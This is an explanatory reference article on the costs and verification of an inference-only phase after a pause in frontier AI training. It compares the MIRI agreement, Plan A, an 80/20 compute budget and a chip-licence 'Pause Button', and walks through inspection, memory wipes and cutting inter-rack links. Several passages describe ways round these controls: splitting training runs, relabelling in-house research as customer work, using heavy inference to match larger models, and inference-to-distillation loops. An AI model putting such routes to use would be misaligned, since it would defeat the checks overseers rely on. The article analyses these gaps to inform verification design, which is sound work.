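# Inference-only service after a pause in frontier AI training: costs, chips and consumer prices

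## What an inference-only phase is

An inference-only phase is a period in which AI companies may keep running the models they already have but may not train more capable ones. Training is the computing that changes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Inference, also called serving, means running a finished model to answer requests without changing its weights. Chatbots and coding assistants run on inference, so they would keep working, but the models behind them would stay largely the same. No country has tried this. Several proposals for slowing AI depend on it but include little detail on how much computing power would move from training to serving, what an answer would then cost to produce, or what people would pay for it.

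### One model, from training run to chat answer

DeepSeek-R1 is a convenient example because its size is public. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 and let anyone download its 671 billion weights. Those weights began as random numbers. In the main training run, a large cluster of chips fed the model text as tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones), and the model predicted each next token. After each batch, the training software calculated how each weight should change to improve the predictions. The chips applied these corrections, called gradients, and moved on to the next batch. DeepSeek then trained the model further, a stage called post-training, by rewarding correct answers until the model learned to reason at length before replying. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,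 estimate that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

From then on the weights stay fixed. At two bytes each, they fill 1.34 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a provider needs 17 H100s just to hold one copy at that precision (own calculation). The model answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store the intermediate results in a working memory called the key-value cache. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

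A single answer takes almost no computing compared with the training run, but all the answers together can take more. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token in training and two for each token in serving. R1 activates about 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so by that rule serving overtakes training after roughly 54 trillion tokens (own calculation). Fireworks AI, which hosts open models for other businesses, handles that many in just over four days, at 13 trillion tokens a day across everything it runs, according to Activant Capital's *Inference Platforms* (2026), an investor's report. Epoch AI had already found, when GPT-4 was the leading model, that serving a model over its lifetime often takes far more computing than training it.

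Providers can get better answers from the same model by using more computing per answer, for instance by letting it reason longer or try several times. Epoch AI estimated that on most language tasks, 10 to 100 times more inference computing could substitute for about 10 times more training. Capability could therefore still rise somewhat during a pause, even with fixed weights, and users who want the best answers would have a reason to consume more tokens.

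### What each job asks of the chips

Prefill is a lot like training because both process many tokens in parallel and keep the arithmetic units busy (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). In decode, by contrast, the chip must read every active weight from memory to produce one token. If it is serving a single user, it does very little arithmetic with each weight, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor, determines the speed.

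SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* work through an example using GLM-5, another open Chinese model. GLM-5 reads about 21 gigabytes of weights per token. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips can move 64 terabytes a second, which limits one user to about 3,050 tokens a second. Real speeds are much lower because starting and synchronising thousands of small operations also takes time.

Providers get around part of the problem by batching, which means answering many users at once so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Batching helps less with the key-value cache, because each conversation has its own and the chip has to read every one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this part of decode stays limited by bandwidth however large the batch. Hardware trends have also worked against decode. Ma and Patterson note that between 2012 and 2022 the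 arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold. A chip bought for training will therefore suit prefill well and decode rather badly, which is one reason to consider chips designed for serving.

The larger difference lies in the traffic between chips. A big training run uses many copies of the model at once, each on its own group of chips and each reading different text. After every step the copies must pool their gradients, or they would drift apart into different models. Copies that serve customers have nothing to tell each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the gap for R1:

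- **Training.** The gradients come to 1.34 terabytes, which each group of chips sends and receives at every step. With a step every ten seconds or so, that is on the order of 10¹¹ bytes a second.
- **Serving.** A group of 72 chips producing 10,000 tokens a second each, at two bytes a token, needs about 1.4 million bytes a second.

The ratio of training traffic to serving traffic between groups of chips is around 100,000 to one. The pair measured a similar ratio on a small test cluster of two servers, where training averaged about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines and serving about 10 kilobytes a second. Chips within a group exchange data constantly during both training and serving, so the contrast holds only between groups. Training methods that rarely synchronise also narrow the gap. Still, a gap this wide makes an inference-only rule look enforceable, because a cap on the network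 between groups could let answers through while making large training runs impractically slow.

The same chips can still do both training and inference. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (May 2026) described how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The chips had previously trained models, and Anthropic wanted to use them to serve its subscribers.

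### How providers sell inference

Most individuals use AI through a free tier with usage limits or a monthly subscription such as Claude Pro. Businesses and software developers more often pay by the token through an API, which lets their programs send requests directly. Providers quote these prices per million tokens and usually charge more for output than for input (the prompt), because generating output (decode) uses the hardware less efficiently.

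If a provider charges API users $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a 2,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer costs 0.45 cents. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, which providers generally bill as output, the cost rises to 1.45 cents. At that rate, the API becomes more expensive than a subscription at an assumed $20 a month only after about 1,400 such questions a month (own calculation). Light subscribers therefore help pay for heavy ones, and paying customers, advertisers or investors cover the cost of the free tier.

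A price per token also means little unless the buyer knows which model produced the token. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which model gave an answer, providers can save money by secretly substituting cheaper computation for the advertised model, and buyers cannot detect this from the text alone when substitutions are rare. A pause would give regulators a separate reason to want such proof.

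### The case for a pause, and the case against

Here, a training pause means an enforced halt or cap on training models more capable than those that exist. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above a computing limit (which R1 exceeded) but let people keep using current models. They argue that nobody knows how to ensure that a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than humans at everything, would reliably share human aims, and that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, wants a shorter stop. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and also known as Plan A, recommends a deal between the same two countries to delay superintelligence to 2040. hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* describes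 the plan's first step as a worldwide pause on new training runs, "probably via something like inference-only verification", with training to resume later under joint rules. The campaign group PauseAI would consider limits on publishing some improvements in how companies train models and in how models run. Limits on the second kind would matter for costs, because those improvements are one way serving gets cheaper.

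All of this assumes that the existing models are safe enough to keep running. Scher and colleagues concede that governments would have to control inference too once someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, or that could automate much of AI research.

Opponents of a pause object for different reasons. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, reject the premise that superintelligence would destroy humanity, according to Semafor's report on the reaction to Plan A. Others worry about the benefits a halt would forgo. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan and supports it, grants that blocking technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, causing avoidable poverty and death. Another objection is rivalry. Scher and colleagues estimate that if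 the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but doubts that even a joint pause would last and prefers measures such as chip export controls. This doubt is probably the most important objection for anyone costing an inference-only phase, because a provider that expects the pause to collapse within two years will not buy equipment that takes five years to pay for itself.

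The loss from a halt may also be smaller than it looks. Semafor's writer thought current models could drive years of innovation and growth even if no better ones ever came, provided someone built enough data centres to run them.

By early December 2026 no country had adopted a training pause. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a United States programme to accelerate AI, which includes asking Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that in September members of Congress unveiled a bill, associated with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Whether such a ban would also pause training depends largely on how far short of superintelligence the law would stop a company.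 That same week, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the AI race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, but asked for practical solutions. The United States and China have a bilateral dialogue on AI, and the think tank IFP recommends using it to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The team behind Plan A puts the chance of its plan or something like it at 5 to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed one of its members.

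### Two stages and three estimates

A pause could begin well before the equipment to police it properly was ready. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres almost at once, but tamper-resistant controls would take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to two years to develop a secure device that sits beside an existing chip, about another year to manufacture and fit it, and at least two years to produce new chips with secure controls built in. Alexander estimates one to two years for the monitoring technology in Plan A. These figures are guesses about products that nobody has yet made at scale, but they all imply a gap.

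Costs on either side of that gap differ enough that this reference uses its own terms for the two phases. *Transitional inference* is serving approved models under interim checks on pre-pause chips, meaning those already made when the pause begins. Providers would use the chips they have, including those they bought for training. *Inference-only service* is the settled phase that follows, in which sites or chips are equipped and checked for serving only. By then providers would also have had time to buy hardware better suited to the work.

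For each stage, a planner has to estimate three quantities. Capacity is the number of tokens the available chips can produce in a given time, and it depends on the model, the length of the prompts and how fast each user expects an answer. Cost per token is what the provider spends on chips, buildings, power and staff, divided by the tokens it sells, so idle chips raise it. Price is what the customer pays, and it can differ greatly from cost. A provider with investors' money to spend may sell below cost to win users. The same provider could charge well above cost if it had few rivals and more demand than its chips could meet, even if the pause had just freed many chips.

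## Deciding what work the rules allow

A planner who bans training more capable models must still decide whether providers may fine-tune their existing models or distil them, which means training a smaller and cheaper model to imitate an existing one. The planner must also decide whether engineers may keep making the serving software more efficient, whether chipmakers may design and build better chips, and whether to limit how much inference anyone can run. These decisions determine much of what a token can later cost. Providers' costs could keep falling during the pause if the rules allow all of this work, but banning all of it would leave every provider with the models, software and chips it had on the first day.

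Four published proposals settle some of these questions, but none settles all of them. They focus mostly on safety and enforcement rather than cost, so a planner who adopts one will have to fill in many details.

### What the proposals would permit

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted the strictest of the four. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. They chose a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a study from a MIRI fellowship, reports that a separate limit of 10²³ would apply to post-training. The agreement would also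 restrict some research, and owners could keep no more than 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations, five months to reach 10²³ and four years to reach 10²⁴ (own calculation), so the chip limit is reasonably consistent with the training limits.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, raises the limit on AI capability over time. In its scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. After a first pause, companies in many countries train better models slowly and in public view. They stop again in the mid-2030s at what Rodriguez and Cox call "top-expert-dominating AI", systems that do what the best human experts do but faster and more cheaply. Meanwhile, according to Antoine Buteau's summary in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, people keep using existing systems for inference,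 products and safety work. Companies also keep building data centres, though governments cap and trade computing power to limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, also lists smaller steps. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One step on his list is a compute budget. Rodriguez and Cox give the example of requiring companies to use 80% of their computing to serve customers and 20% for research and development, but nobody has worked this out as a rule. It would also not be a pause, because companies could still train models with the research share. If all 220,000 chips in Colossus 1, the data centre Anthropic rented, were H100s, the research share would be 44,000 of them. Running at half speed, they would reach MIRI's 10²⁴ limit in about 13 hours (own calculation).

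The fourth proposal, the "Compute Pause Button", is mainly about enforcement. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) mention 10²⁵ FLOP as the kind of ceiling regulators often discuss, and would have an expert panel lower it as training becomes more efficient. Governments could enforce the ceiling by licensing each chip for a fixed number of operations, restricting how many chips can work together, and setting production quotas.

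| Proposal | Limit on training | Fine-tuning and distillation | More efficient serving | New chips | Cap on inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, with the related treaty text | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring above 10²² | Legal within the training limits; 10²³ for post-training | Restricted research, with a probable exemption for methods that leave weights alone | Restrictions on better designs; tracking of new production | None while models are safe to run |
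| Plan A of the AI Futures Project | First a pause, then a moving ceiling on capability | Case by case; no further advanced open-weight models | Public research, with slower progress in algorithms | Continued building under cap-and-trade | Ceilings that depend on users' privacy |
| 80/20 budget in Rodriguez and Cox | 20% of computing for all research and development | Depends on what counts as research | No term | No term | None for customers |
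| Pause Button of Al Ramiah and colleagues | A ceiling that an expert panel revises | Legal under the ceiling | Not among the listed mechanisms | Production quotas | None by name, but chip licences could act as one |

### Fine-tuning and distilling existing models

Businesses often fine-tune models, usually to fit them to their own documents or house style. Fine-tuning is still training because it changes the weights. The clearest definitions are in a treaty text closely related to MIRI's agreement, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's *Article II* defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, so the relevant threshold for models a provider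 already owns is 10²³, not 10²⁴.

That leaves plenty of room for ordinary customers. Fine-tuning R1 on 100 million tokens of company documents takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, using the rule of six operations per active weight per token. This is hundreds of times below the level at which monitoring starts. A provider could train R1 on 45 billion tokens before needing approval and on 450 billion before reaching the post-training limit (own calculation).

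The weak point is how operations are counted across runs. Ruiloba Portilla describes the 10²³ limit as one on runs. If regulators apply it to each run separately, ten successive runs could put a further 10²⁴ operations into the same model. Al Ramiah and colleagues worry about this kind of splitting and describe one possible remedy, in which secure processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result and an auditor adds up all the operations that produced the final weights, back to their random starting values. But applying the limit literally to this lifetime total would stop all fine-tuning of any model already over it, including R1. A running total that starts on the first day of the pause would avoid both problems.

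Distillation matters more for costs, because a smaller model needs fewer chips for every answer. Suppose a provider wants to replace R1 for simple questions with a model of 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens written by R1. Training the small model takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations, which MIRI's agreement would allow with approval. Writing the tokens takes R1 another 7.4 × 10²², at two operations per active weight for each token. If the regulator counts both, the total is 1.2 × 10²³ (own calculation). The run is then legal if the small model starts from random weights, where the limit is 10²⁴, but illegal if it starts from an existing small model, where the limit is lower. The agreement's definition of FLOP does not make clear whether the teacher's work counts, so a planner should decide this explicitly.

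The provider would also need to use an approved training method. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to confirm that medium-sized training runs use only permitted methods, for instance from a whitelist, and no new ones. Established distillation methods could presumably be whitelisted, but improved versions would have to wait for approval.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is much less useful here as a rulebook because it deliberately leaves most of these decisions to negotiation. One critic complains that it contains no procedure for making them, and quotes an episode set in 2031 in which a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, meaning models that pick up new abilities while they work. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree to one. In a reply to the critique, one of the scenario's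 authors defended settling matters case by case and said it would still be a large improvement on the present. That may be right politically, but it is awkward for a provider that has to decide this year whether to pay for a distilled model.

The episode does point to a rule that any inference-only phase needs, a ban on models that learn from their customers while serving them. Such a model changes its weights as it runs, so allowing it would remove the distinction between training and inference on which the phase depends.

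According to the same critic, Plan A also bans further advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. The author replied that the plan would still work without this ban. The ban is one of the more important details for costs, because hosts that cannot get new open models are weaker competitors.

### Serving software and chips

Most savings in serving come from engineering that customers never notice, such as better batching, tighter management of the key-value cache and faster low-level code. Whether this work could continue under MIRI's approach depends on how two clauses fit together. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models" where they would raise capability or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". That clause alone seems to ban cheaper serving, but the definition of those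 methods excludes anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, and gives prompting as its example.

The most natural reading is that batching and cache software stay legal and that new model architectures do not, even if their only benefit is a smaller cache. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the chip has less to read, is harder to classify because it changes the trained weights without training the model further. It is also among the more valuable savings, because decode spends so much of its time reading weights. The treaty's research office could decide whether quantisation is allowed, since it would sort restricted research into *Controlled* work, which may continue under monitoring, and *Banned* work. Someone planning a pause on these terms would want that ruling before estimating costs.

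Article VIII is stricter about chips. It restricts advances in making AI chips and the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips", with no exception for chips that can only serve models. Factories could apparently keep making existing designs, because Scher and colleagues expect new chips to appear and want to track them. Designing a new inference-specialised chip would require the research office to class the design as Controlled. The article's stated purpose is to prevent research that advances frontier capabilities or makes the treaty harder to carry out. A better serving chip that can also train models could do either. A chip with a single model built into its circuits is much less likely to do so, so an exception for such chips seems worth negotiating.

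Plan A lets companies build data centres, but Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he wants those built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal breaks down. Otherwise the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before and go even faster. This condition makes sense as deterrence, but it means lenders could suddenly lose their collateral in a diplomatic crisis, so they would presumably charge more interest.

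### Why heavier inference can defeat a limit on training

A limit on training works as a safety rule only if the amount of computing used in training is a fair guide to what a model can do. Inference makes it a weaker guide, because a model with fixed weights gives better answers when it uses more computing on each one. The extra computing helps most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and on work that takes people a long time.

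The philosopher Toby Ord set out the problem in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He suggests a rule of thumb, in powers of ten:

effective scale = training computing + 0.7 × extra inference computing

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, right at MIRI's limit, would still be legal if it were run with 10,000 times the usual inference. Those four powers of ten in inference are worth about 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 powers of ten in training, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations. Ord expects people to do this first on a small number of important tasks, where the expense is bearable. He concludes that heavy inference threatens regulation by training thresholds, though he notes that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computing does not help. Those plateaus were shifting when he wrote, as OpenAI had just shown its o3 model making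 use of 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model.

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla checked the argument against public test results. He grouped the results by the computing used to train each model and the number of tokens it used on the test, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He estimates that, in general, cutting training computing by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference (10¹·⁴). His two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 10¹·² (own calculation), so the estimate is rough.

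Ord's rule implies almost the same rate, since 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43. The two men differ over how far inference can substitute for training. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores flattened beyond some number of tokens in every period he looked at, and that models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. On this evidence, a 10²⁴ model cannot match a 10²⁷ model just by using more tokens. The rate also varied by task. He compared two OpenAI models released together, one with nine times the training of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on a scientific coding test, but the smaller gained more on another test. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful if whoever sets them allows for what inference can add.

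This result is moderately reassuring, but it is based on limited data. The tests are weighted towards science and mathematics, the training figures for most closed models are estimates, and the analysis leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, which somebody with 10,000 times the usual computing would probably use. The useful number of tokens has also grown over time on most of the tests. Some of that growth came from newer models, which a pause would stop. The rest could continue, because the treaty text exempts methods that don't change the weights, which include better ways of organising a model's attempts.

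Ord's second worry is a loop in which inference feeds back into training. A developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model of similar size to give the same answers quickly, and repeats this with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round, its software played 25,000 games, using a search through possible moves to improve on the model's choices. It then trained the model to predict the search's results. With a language model, much of the computing in each round would count as inference, and the training step might stay below the post-training limit.

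Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether companies run such loops, but he found that the conditions for them exist. The cost of running one standard set of tests at a given level of performance had fallen about 73-fold a year (other ways of averaging his figures give anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold), and cheaper inference makes training data cheaper to produce. He regards this as the harder problem for thresholds. It is also the best argument for restricting research on efficient serving, which would otherwise be hard to justify in a safety treaty. A milder remedy is to count the inference that produces training data towards the training limit. Inspectors would then have to establish what a data centre's output was for, which is much harder than measuring how much it produced.

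### What a cap on inference would add

Scher and colleagues leave inference uncapped because they assume the pause comes before anyone has a model that is dangerous just to run or that can automate much of AI research. If it comes later, they expect more invasive controls. The pause could easily come too late. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and Plan A's scenario has the deal in 2029. A planner working to those dates should expect to need some control on inference from the start.

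Ord explains that including inference in a threshold would be difficult because the threshold would have to identify dangerous uses of a model, rather than dangerous models as a training threshold does. The same model can be harmless when one customer uses it and far more capable when another does.

One type of cap would limit the number of tokens a model could use on each answer. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so if Ruiloba Portilla's totals cover one pass through the test, the weaker models used about 8,000 tokens a question and the stronger ones about 560 (own calculation). Paying customers routinely ask for 8,000 tokens of reasoning, so a cap low enough to stop weaker models from making up for lower ability with more tokens would spoil the product. Users could also get round the cap by dividing a problem into parts.

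A cap on the whole fleet of serving chips would limit how many AI workers could run at once, which is the relevant limit if the concern is automated research. It would not limit the computing used for a single answer. Ord's first case would therefore be unaffected, because a few enormous jobs fit easily under any national total. The cap would also restrict supply to every customer to restrain a handful of them.

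Plan A includes something like fleet ceilings, though they are meant for monitoring. According to the critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world could use 100,000 H100-equivalents for inference in which providers promise to keep no record of what consumers ask, another 100 million under a partial, probabilistic version of that promise, and 100 billion with no promise. The last two limits are far too high to restrict inference early on. The first is less than half the number of chips in Colossus 1, so fully private inference would be scarce from the beginning. The critic objects to the surveillance this implies, and the author replied that the plan could allow a much larger private share.

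The Pause Button could cap inference by accident, because its chip licences count operations without regard to their purpose. An H100 that serves customers at half speed all year performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations, so its licence has to allow that many. Licences for 64 such chips would together allow 10²⁴ operations, enough for a training run that MIRI's agreement would forbid (own calculation). If the authority issued smaller licences to prevent this, it would also restrict service to customers. To prevent such training without restricting service, the licences would have to be combined with some check on what the chips are doing or limits on how they connect.

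The 80/20 budget comes closest to targeting the actual danger, because it divides computing by purpose. An AI agent running experiments for its developer would count towards the 20%, even though it is doing inference, while the same agent working for an outside customer would count towards the 80%. Companies would have an incentive to relabel their own research as customer work, for instance by selling research agents to a subsidiary. A company could also increase its research allowance by serving more, since every four additional chips for customers would permit one more for research. Even so, a ceiling on developers' own use, with a duty to report very large single jobs, would achieve most of what a general cap is for without restricting ordinary customers.

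### Strict rules or loose ones

Much of the case for strict rules rests on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the computing needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three every year. If that continues, a run of 10²⁴ operations will in two years do what 9 × 10²⁴ does today, about double R1. In ten years it will do what 6 × 10²⁸ does today (own calculation). The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit and would eventually be policing home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable and perhaps impossible. Algorithms also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven by itself. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop the research, although they call such restrictions normally a bad idea.

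In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader proposed security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced results. Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, on top of the usual harm from restricting speech. Another participant said secrecy could be unstable, because if the American and Chinese governments both held a secret and extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. Plan A instead calls for publishing research, so that no company gains much by racing to a discovery, and tries to make most progress come from bigger training runs, which inspectors can see. The obvious weakness is that a published breakthrough also reaches any hidden project.

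The case for loose rules starts from the harm strict ones would do. The think tank IFP warns against taking any decision to slow AI lightly, and fears that a backlash could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Those who favour strict rules can answer that people would still gain a great deal from existing AI under a freeze. Kokotajlo, who does not want a permanent freeze, thinks that even today's AI would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. That answer supports limits on what models can do, but not on serving software and chips, because those limits would also keep existing AI expensive and so slow the benefits that the freeze is supposed to preserve.

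The rules could also tightly limit the supply of computing while letting research on algorithms continue. A commenter in the same discussion proposed this as "Plan A*" and guessed that in many cases it would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Under such a pause, providers would have sophisticated software but too few chips.

How strict the rules should be depends mostly on how long the pause is meant to last. Over two years, a conservative threshold can still work despite a ninefold gain in training efficiency, and restricting research on serving would cost customers money for little extra safety. Over the decades that MIRI has in mind, no fixed threshold will keep working unless research is also controlled. Even then, software that only serves existing weights faster has the strongest case for an exemption, as long as the regulator counts the training data that the software helps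 produce.

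## Converting training data centres to serving

Rules settle what a provider may run. Engineers and inspectors then have to make a building full of training hardware keep to them, and the work has a fairly natural order:

1. Governments count their AI chips and declare where they are.
2. Owners move scattered chips into monitored sites, or register them where they stand.
3. For each site, the regulator either has the chips switched off until checks exist or lets them serve under on-site inspection.
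4. Operators clear the chips' memory and load approved models.
5. Engineers fit the checking equipment.
6. The site returns to full service.

Transitional inference takes place between the third and sixth steps. Most of the equipment for the fifth step has not gone beyond designs, prototypes and laboratory tests, so the overhead estimates below are based on a few measurements and many guesses.

### Counting and gathering the chips

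Most AI chips sit in a small number of very large buildings, which makes them easier to count. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about Plan A, Daniel Kokotajlo says about 99% of the computing useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If chips are distributed in the same way as computing, the other 1% is about 200,000 chips, nearly as many as in Colossus 1 (own calculation).

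Outsiders can't yet confirm the 99% figure. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them, which leaves hundreds of thousands to millions with no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show which building it is in. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its public database of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Governments and owners therefore have to declare many of the sites on the list. Inspectors can check the large ones against satellite images, which reliably show sites above roughly 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s).

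Kokotajlo thinks it matters most that each government knows where its own chips are. A government that has lost track of smuggled chips cannot prove good faith even if it wants a deal, so he would either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them. A domestic register is cheap to start before any pause. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A's version, in which chip factories, their customers and data centres register and accept inspections, and customers need permission to resell chips.

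Moving chips into monitored facilities is more disruptive than registering their locations, because relocated chips can't serve users until the new site has the heavy power and cooling that AI servers need. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations, but only MIRI's agreement requires owners to move them. The difference affects enforcement more than capacity, because nearly all the computing can stay where it is if Kokotajlo's 99% is about right. A hospital running a small model on one server could continue, since it would be under MIRI's 16-chip limit.

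### Switching chips off or serving under inspection

Under MIRI's agreement, the operator by default powers off any chips that inspectors cannot yet verify, and inspectors keep confirming that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutting off power a reliable last resort because the operator can cut it to a whole facility from one point.

The wait could be long, because secure add-on devices may take two to three years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing narrow-purpose hardware. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, requires a timeframe of weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers already sell, but this is a goal for a system that is still being designed. A chip with a five-year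 working life that stands idle for two years loses 40% of that life (own calculation), while its owner keeps paying for it.

On-site inspection keeps most of this capacity working in the meantime, and seven of the eight proposals include it. Inspectors can begin with jobs that need no new equipment, such as counting machines, watching who enters and what they touch, and checking that technicians have unplugged the cables between racks. If a site the size of Colossus 1 needed 50 inspectors at $300,000 a year each, including travel and housing, they would cost $15 million a year. The site's 220,000 chips would have cost about $8.8 billion at Astral Codex Ten's figure of $40,000 per H100, so the inspectors would add less than 0.2% of the chips' purchase price each year (own calculation; the staffing is a guess).

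For most large sites, serving under inspection looks like a better choice than switching off. Switching off makes sense where owners refuse to admit inspectors, or where customers don't need the chips yet. Many chips may be in that second group just after a pause, and they could stay off until the proper equipment is available, at little cost to anyone but their owners. A planner can then convert the newest and best-connected sites first.

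Operators can also convert a site one hall at a time. If fitting the equipment takes two weeks a hall and the site has ten halls, the site loses 10% of its capacity for 20 weeks, but customers never lose the service.

### Clearing memory and loading approved models

A training cluster's memory holds data that serving doesn't need, such as half-trained weights and the running totals used to update them. The operator has to erase this data and show the inspectors that it is gone before loading anything.

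Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to wipe memory without trusting the operator's hardware. Inspectors supply enough random numbers to fill the memory, the operator stores them, and the inspectors ask for them back. The operator can return all the numbers only if it has stored them all, which leaves no room for other data. Amodo Design tried this on a tray of Nvidia H200s and aims to complete a wipe in minutes. A first test suggested that a whole rack would take about 24 hours. The solid-state drives seem to account for much of that time, and keeping them outside the rack might cut it to about 43 minutes.

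A single 24-hour wipe at conversion hardly matters, but the lost time adds up if inspectors repeat it during the pause to stop anything from building up in a rack's memory. A 24-hour wipe takes 3.3% of a rack's time if done monthly and 14.3% if done weekly. A 43-minute wipe takes 0.4% if done weekly and 3% if done daily (own calculation). Frequent wiping is therefore impractical with the method as first tested, but it would be tolerable if the drives were removed.

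The operator next loads models from an approved list. The regulator can keep a hash of each model, a short number computed from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Inspectors compare it with the hash of the file on site. Loading needs a separate, supervised route because the limit on ordinary traffic would make it too slow. DeepSeek-R1's 1.34 terabytes would take 37 hours to enter a rack at 10 megabytes a second, a plausible limit for ordinary traffic, but just over two minutes at 10 gigabytes a second (own calculation). Providers that host thousands of fine-tuned models for business customers would also need a quick way to get them approved in bulk, since each one is technically a new set of weights.

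### Cutting the fast links between racks

Data centres built for training have two networks. The back-end network carries gradients between racks at very high speed, and the front-end network carries prompts, answers and the occasional model file. Serving needs little traffic between groups of chips, so engineers can remove the back-end network and limit the speed of the front-end one. This check could start sooner than any of the others.

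Some serving methods do span racks, and these would work less well. Large providers often run prefill on one set of machines and decode on another, sending each conversation's key-value cache between them. R1 needs about 70 kilobytes of cache for each token, so a 10,000-token prompt produces 0.7 gigabytes. Sending that out of a rack at 10 megabytes a second would take 70 seconds. A single H100 on the second rack, running at half its rated speed, could process the prompt again in about 1.5 seconds (own calculation, from R1's published dimensions). Providers would therefore run both stages in the same rack and give up some of the benefit of specialised machines. They would also have to route a returning customer's request to the rack that holds the old cache, or recompute it.

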